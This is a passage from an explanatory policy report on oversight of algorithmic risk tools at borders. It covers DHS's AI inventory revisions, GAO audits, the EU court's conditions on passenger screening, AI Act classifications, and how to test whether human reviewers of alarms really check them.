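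Some high-impact tools were already in use without the required safeguards. ICE agents had been using Mobile Fortify since May 2025, but the agency had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan and had set up neither a fail-safe nor an appeal process. CBP's social media tool became operational in January 2025. Its entry lists testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training and user feedback as in progress, an appeal process as in place, and a fail-safe as not applicable.

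DHS missed the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Justice Department and several other agencies had not published updates either. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse it from its legal obligations. Agencies had known about similar requirements since March 2024.

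Other departments complied by completing the required safeguard entries or by reducing the number of uses that needed them. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and exempted four others by retiring them or moving them to pre-deployment. The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. Waivers were rare, and the Energy Department used one for a document search tool that did not need it, because the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

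### The July revision

DHS published its revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries, but it had also weakened the classification or status of some systems:

- **Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity:** CBP downgraded this tool from high-impact without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard entries that it had already completed.
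- **Consular Consolidated Database:** DHS downgraded this visa fraud tool too, but explained that it serves as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.
- **License Plate Capture and Analysis:** ICE moved this tool back to pilot status without explanation and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". The tool had been operational since September 2025.

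Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit policy group, called the first change perhaps the most troubling. OMB requires a public justification for such decisions, so CBP appears to have broken the rule unless it published its reasons elsewhere or the law prevented it from doing so. ICE can exempt the licence plate tool as a pilot only if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, and the tool's new label is not evidence of those limits.

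Some changes made the inventory more informative. DHS reclassified a TSA screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact, the only tool it moved up to that category, and described its safeguards. However, DHS listed an appeal process as not applicable. Bowman criticised this because an error could cause someone to miss a flight or be detained. ICE disclosed that the translation software it uses in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although in January it had listed the software as not yet deployed.

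DHS also retired four uses. One was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. Another was a high-impact Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. DHS had listed it as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024.

### Cargo scores and vehicle scans

FedScoop's accounts of the January and July inventories do not mention CBP's cargo scores or its vehicle-scan algorithms, so they give no classification or test results for either. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* calls ATS a "decision support tool", but that label does not determine whether OMB's definition applies. The hand-written weight set may not belong in the inventory. DHS's 2024 inventory did include a separate CBP system that uses AI to select passengers for extra checks and feeds its results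 into ATS.

Vehicle-scan software that learns from images counts as AI. While CBP is testing it, the inventory could list it as pre-deployment or as a pilot. Nextgov mentions an entry called "Anomaly Detections" among DHS's law enforcement systems, but the name does not show whether it concerns vehicles. If CBP starts using such software to refer drivers, it will need either to complete the minimum practices or to explain why the output is not a principal basis for its decisions.

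A high-impact label would not guarantee useful information about testing. In the 2024 inventory, CBP used the same paragraph for every rights- or safety-impacting system for which it had not requested an extension. In it, CBP said that it had tested the system and dealt with its risks, but that the details might be sensitive for law enforcement. Just Security objected that information about CBP One, a public app for asylum seekers, could hardly all be sensitive, since DHS had already published many details about the app.

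### A broader power to waive the rules

A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, notice to Congress or an expiry date.

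A waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so if DHS waives one of OMB's minimum practices, it must still meet OMB's conditions on reporting and annual renewal. Bowman's criticism applies more clearly to DHS's own rules, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts the condition will restrain the officer much, because a capable officer could always write a justification.

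### What an inventory can show and what an audit can

Agencies report their own AI uses, so their inventories can contain errors or omit uses. In an earlier review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it reported that DHS did not check whether its entries were correctly described, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not AI. FedScoop reports that, according to the FBI's top AI official, the bureau has 139 approved uses, more than twice as many as its public inventory lists.

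Even an accurate entry rarely shows how often a system is wrong. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the entries for contractor-supplied uses in the 2024 inventory included performance metrics. The safeguard entries mainly record whether an agency has completed a step, so an entry for completed testing would be the same for a detector that found 90% of threats as for one that found 6%.

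Recent assessments of DHS differ. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the January inventory. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The assessments may differ because an entry of "in progress" fills in the required field but also shows that an agency is using a tool before finishing its safeguards.

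Auditors can ask for test reports, interview officers and check whether an agency's measures make sense. GAO's audit of ATS found that CBP had chosen new cargo rules without evidence that they would find more threats. Its audit of vehicle scanners found that officials could not define two of their three main performance measures. An inventory that recorded only whether CBP had tested or monitored the system would show neither problem.

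GAO audits only a few systems at a time, often years apart, and cannot report an error rate that the agency never measured. An inventory covers far more systems, and outsiders can compare its versions. Critics discovered this way that CBP had deleted its safeguard entries. DHS could make the inventory more useful by adding each system's true positive and false positive rates, with the number and type of cases tested. It could sometimes do this without revealing how a system selects targets, as GAO did in 2012 when it published both rates for ATS but not the rules or weights behind them.

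## European Union law on automated risk assessment at borders

American agencies must add safeguards when a decision relies heavily on an AI system's output. Under European Union (EU) law, the requirements depend more on what the software assesses. The law sets strict conditions for software that rates a traveller and far fewer for software that rates the traveller's cargo, even if both lead to the same search.

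The strictest conditions come from *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Belgian human rights group had challenged Belgium's law implementing a 2016 EU directive on passenger name records, the data that airlines collect with a booking, such as names, itinerary, contact details and method of payment. The directive requires governments to screen every passenger on flights into and out of the EU.

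### How the passenger check works

Airlines send the records to a national passenger information unit before departure, and the unit runs two automated checks. The first checks each passenger against databases, such as lists of wanted people. The second compares the booking with preset criteria, which are patterns that police associate with a particular crime. A hypothetical criterion for drug couriers might combine a last-minute cash booking, a very short stay and a certain route.

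Staff review each match by "non-automated means" and can then pass it, case by case, to the police or another national authority, which decides what to do under its country's law (Thönnes, 2021).

The two checks produce different errors. A database match is wrong if the passenger merely shares a name with a wanted person, and an officer can often settle that by comparing birth dates. A match with preset criteria resembles a nuisance alarm. It is harder to settle because the passenger really did make a booking that fits the criteria, perhaps to attend a funeral, so an officer needs other evidence to rule out a crime.

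### Five wrong matches out of six

The Court cited European Commission figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, staff found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks to be false matches. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, highlights this figure in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) and regrets that the Court upheld the directive.

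The figure implies a positive predictive value of at most 17%. The true value is probably lower, because a match that survives review is only a reason to investigate further. It is still far higher than in the container example, where one alarm in 22,000 was real. One reason is that the databases list people the police are already looking for.

Fifteen governments submitted observations to the Court. The security argument for the system, which governments had written into the directive, is that checking databases finds only people the authorities already know, while analysing bookings can also find people nobody suspected. The analysis has to cover every passenger because nobody knows in advance whom to leave out.

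The Court accepted that fighting terrorism and serious crime could justify a serious intrusion into the privacy of all these passengers. It acknowledged that the many false matches made the system less suitable for that purpose, but still found it suitable because the checks had identified some real risks and staff could remove errors before the police acted. The system's legality therefore depends on this human review.

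### The Court's conditions

The Court upheld the directive only on a narrow reading. Governments may not screen all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The Court also set conditions for the automated checks:

- **Databases:** *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that units may use only databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert. The databases must be non-discriminatory and relate to serious crime linked to air travel.
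- **Criteria:** The preset criteria must not discriminate directly or indirectly. They must be specific, and they must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt.
- **Human review:** Staff must review every match individually. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that governments must give reviewers clear and precise rules, that units must keep reliable records, and that the reviewer's result takes precedence over the software's.
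- **Challenge:** Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches a court, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. This limit affected real plans, since Thönnes had noted the year before that policy papers discussed such systems as a likely source of preset criteria.

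The scope of the Court's ruling is unclear. Read narrowly, it would allow a unit to train a model, have staff approve it and then run it unchanged. But the Court's reasons also apply to a model that never changes, because if nobody can explain why the software flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot contest it.

The customs fraud model DATE was retrained every week in simulation. If a unit used it this way on passengers without approving each new version, the unit would violate even the narrow rule. The judgment interprets a directive on passengers, so it does not stop customs from using DATE on cargo.

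### Which border uses are high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) (AI Act) sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The list in the European Union's *Annex III* includes four uses in migration, asylum and border control:

1. lie detectors and similar tools
2. assessing the risk that a person entering the EU poses to security or health, or the risk of irregular migration
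3. helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
4. detecting, recognising or identifying people, except by checking travel documents

All four concern people, and the category does not include cargo. The Act's reason for the category, given in the European Union's *Recital 60 High-risk AI systems in migration and asylum*, is that border decisions affect people who are often vulnerable and who depend on the outcome.

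A separate category covers law enforcement, including the profiling of people in criminal investigations. Under Recital 59, systems intended for administrative proceedings by customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems. Recital 42, the closest to cargo screening, concerns the Act's ban on using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. According to this recital, the ban does not cover customs tools that predict where illicit goods are likely to be, for example from known trafficking routes.

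Software that predicts which containers hold drugs is therefore not banned and is generally not high-risk. The Act can also treat AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in products such as machinery, but software that searches for contraband is unlikely to qualify as one.

The Act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, and the US memorandum has a similar exclusion. A passenger unit's hand-written criteria may therefore fall outside the Act, although the Court's conditions still apply to them. A listed system can also avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task that poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people.

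Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe’s Borders* (2024) calls the classification "particularly problematic" and argues that the Act's exceptions and gaps will make it harder to hold authorities accountable.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
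- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Another article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, though the Act sets no minimum detection rate for border systems.

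The Act describes automation bias as relying too much on the output. It does not mention the opposite error, rejecting correct alarms, which was common among airport screeners. An authority could comply with this part of the Act by training its officers to question the software, and detect fewer threats as a result.

Security and border authorities have several exceptions:

- The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
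- Authorities register their high-risk border and law enforcement systems in a section of the EU database that is closed to the public.
- Two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. EU or national law can remove this requirement for border control or law enforcement if it considers the requirement disproportionate.
- In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk system before it has been authorised. They must apply for authorisation without undue delay, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop and discard the results.

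The Court's conditions for passenger data already apply, but none of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do yet. Those requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include the border uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

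### Cargo screening and the customs reform

The EU screens cargo data through Import Control System 2, which it extended from air freight to sea, road and rail between 2021 and 2025. Carriers, postal operators and others in the supply chain file a declaration that describes the goods, the sender and the recipient. For most containers from distant ports, the declaration is due 24 hours before loading, as in the United States.

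Customs in the country where the goods will first enter the EU analyses the data for security risks and shares the results with other countries on the route. Its officers can ask for more information, order an inspection on arrival or tell the carrier not to load the goods. For air cargo, they can also require the carrier to screen a suspicious item before the flight.

The European Union's new customs code, *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026), will change who does this analysis. It creates an EU Customs Authority, based in Lille, and a central data platform, the EU Customs Data Hub. The European Parliament's *Deal reached on Union Customs Code reform* says the hub will replace at least 111 existing software systems. The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026) reported in September that the reform had entered into force and that the EU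 would introduce the changes gradually.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Most of the new customs code applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk border systems |
| 1 July 2028 | The hub starts handling online purchases from outside the EU |
| 1 March 2031 | Other traders may use the hub |
| 1 March 2034 | All traders must use it |

The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the version sent to Parliament three weeks before the code's adoption, sets out four steps from data to inspection. Automated analysis first produces a "risk signal", and an automatic process or a person then determines whether a risk is present. The EU authority or a national one issues a "control recommendation", and national customs decides whether to inspect. The code allows AI in the analysis and treats an automated act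 as the act of the authority that used the system, so customs remains responsible for mistakes made by the software.

Under a "comply or explain" rule, national customs must explain their decision to the EU authority only if they do not follow its recommendation. This is nearly the reverse of the Court's rule for passengers, under which the human reviewer's result takes precedence. The explanations could usefully show where officers have information that the software lacks. But a busy officer will find it easier to agree, which could worsen automation bias. Customs could reduce this risk by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where officers agree.

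Goods that customs does not select for checks within a set period count as released. A missed threat can therefore enter the EU without anyone deciding to admit it.

The code deals better with the problem of selective labels. It lists random inspections among the methods for identifying risks and requires customs to record the results of all inspections in the hub, whether the goods were selected by software or at random. The Commission must also evaluate risk management at least once a year and publish the non-sensitive findings. If countries carry out enough random inspections, the EU could estimate how much ordinary contraband its software misses.

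Under the Council of the European Union's text, traders must pay for transporting and handling goods that customs wants to examine. A false positive therefore costs customs less than it costs the economy as a whole. An authority that counted only its own costs would set the alarm threshold too low.

### A truck and its driver

Suppose a truck arrives at the EU's border and software flags a dense patch in the X-ray image of its trailer. Officers unload the cargo, question the driver for two hours and find machine parts. They have treated the driver as a suspect, although the software assessed only the trailer.

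The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so its status depends on what the developer designed it to assess. The classifications below apply the Act's wording to this example.

| What the software does | Probable status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Looks for drugs or weapons in the image | Not high-risk |
| Scores the cargo from its documents | Not high-risk |
| Looks for people hidden in the trailer | High-risk, because it detects people |
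| Rates the driver from past journeys | High-risk, because it assesses a person |
| Combines the driver's history and the cargo data in one score | Probably high-risk |

Two models that analyse the same image could therefore fall under different rules. Lithuania's image system, which scores trucks and wagons and looks for undeclared items, would mostly belong in the first row, while a version that searched for stowaways would belong in the third.

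The last row is the hardest to classify. A developer could call the result a cargo score even if the driver's history contributed most of the points. Classification is also difficult when a self-employed driver owns the truck, because a risk profile of the business is also a profile of the driver. The new customs code combines these assessments by allowing automated analysis to select goods, vehicles, businesses and people for checks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, could help settle such cases once final.

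A test based on effects, like the American one, would depend on how much the alarm influenced the search and how seriously the search affected the driver. The European test is easier to apply before anyone uses the system, but it can leave a driver without the Act's protection because the software analyzed the trailer rather than the driver.

Data protection law partly fills this gap if customs links the alarm to an identifiable driver. It generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing with legal or similarly serious effects, unless a law allows them and provides safeguards. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit agency argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

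By the same reasoning, a customs alarm could count as an automated decision if officers almost always act on it. But that would extend the ruling from credit to border control, and a court might find a two-hour delay less serious than the refusal of a loan. The driver may also struggle to find out what happened, because the customs code lets authorities restrict access to personal data if disclosure would jeopardise inspections, and sometimes withhold the reasons for the restriction.

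### Is a few seconds enough for a review?

Neither the Court nor the AI Act sets a minimum time for a review. How long it should take depends on what the officer has to check. A few seconds may be enough to see that a passenger and a wanted person have different birth dates, but probably not to judge whether an unusual booking suggests trafficking, look for innocent explanations and record the reasons, as the Court's conditions require.

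More time does not guarantee a good review either, because some threats are hard to recognise however long an officer looks.

The passenger figures are a better test. Staff who reject five out of six matches are clearly not just approving the software's matches. Suppose a unit receives 600 matches and a careful review would reject 500. If hurried staff catch only half of those errors, they send the police 250 false matches along with the 100 that deserve investigation, so about 70% of the people they refer should have been cleared.

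One officer can review 600 matches in less than three and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but needs 100 hours at ten minutes each. A unit without that much staff time could narrow its criteria so that the software flags fewer people, at the risk of missing more real threats.

An authority could check the quality of its reviews by mixing in cases with known answers, as airports do with projected threats. These would include false matches that officers should reject and correct matches they should confirm. If officers approve nearly everything, including the planted false matches, the review is probably not what the Court intended, however long it takes.
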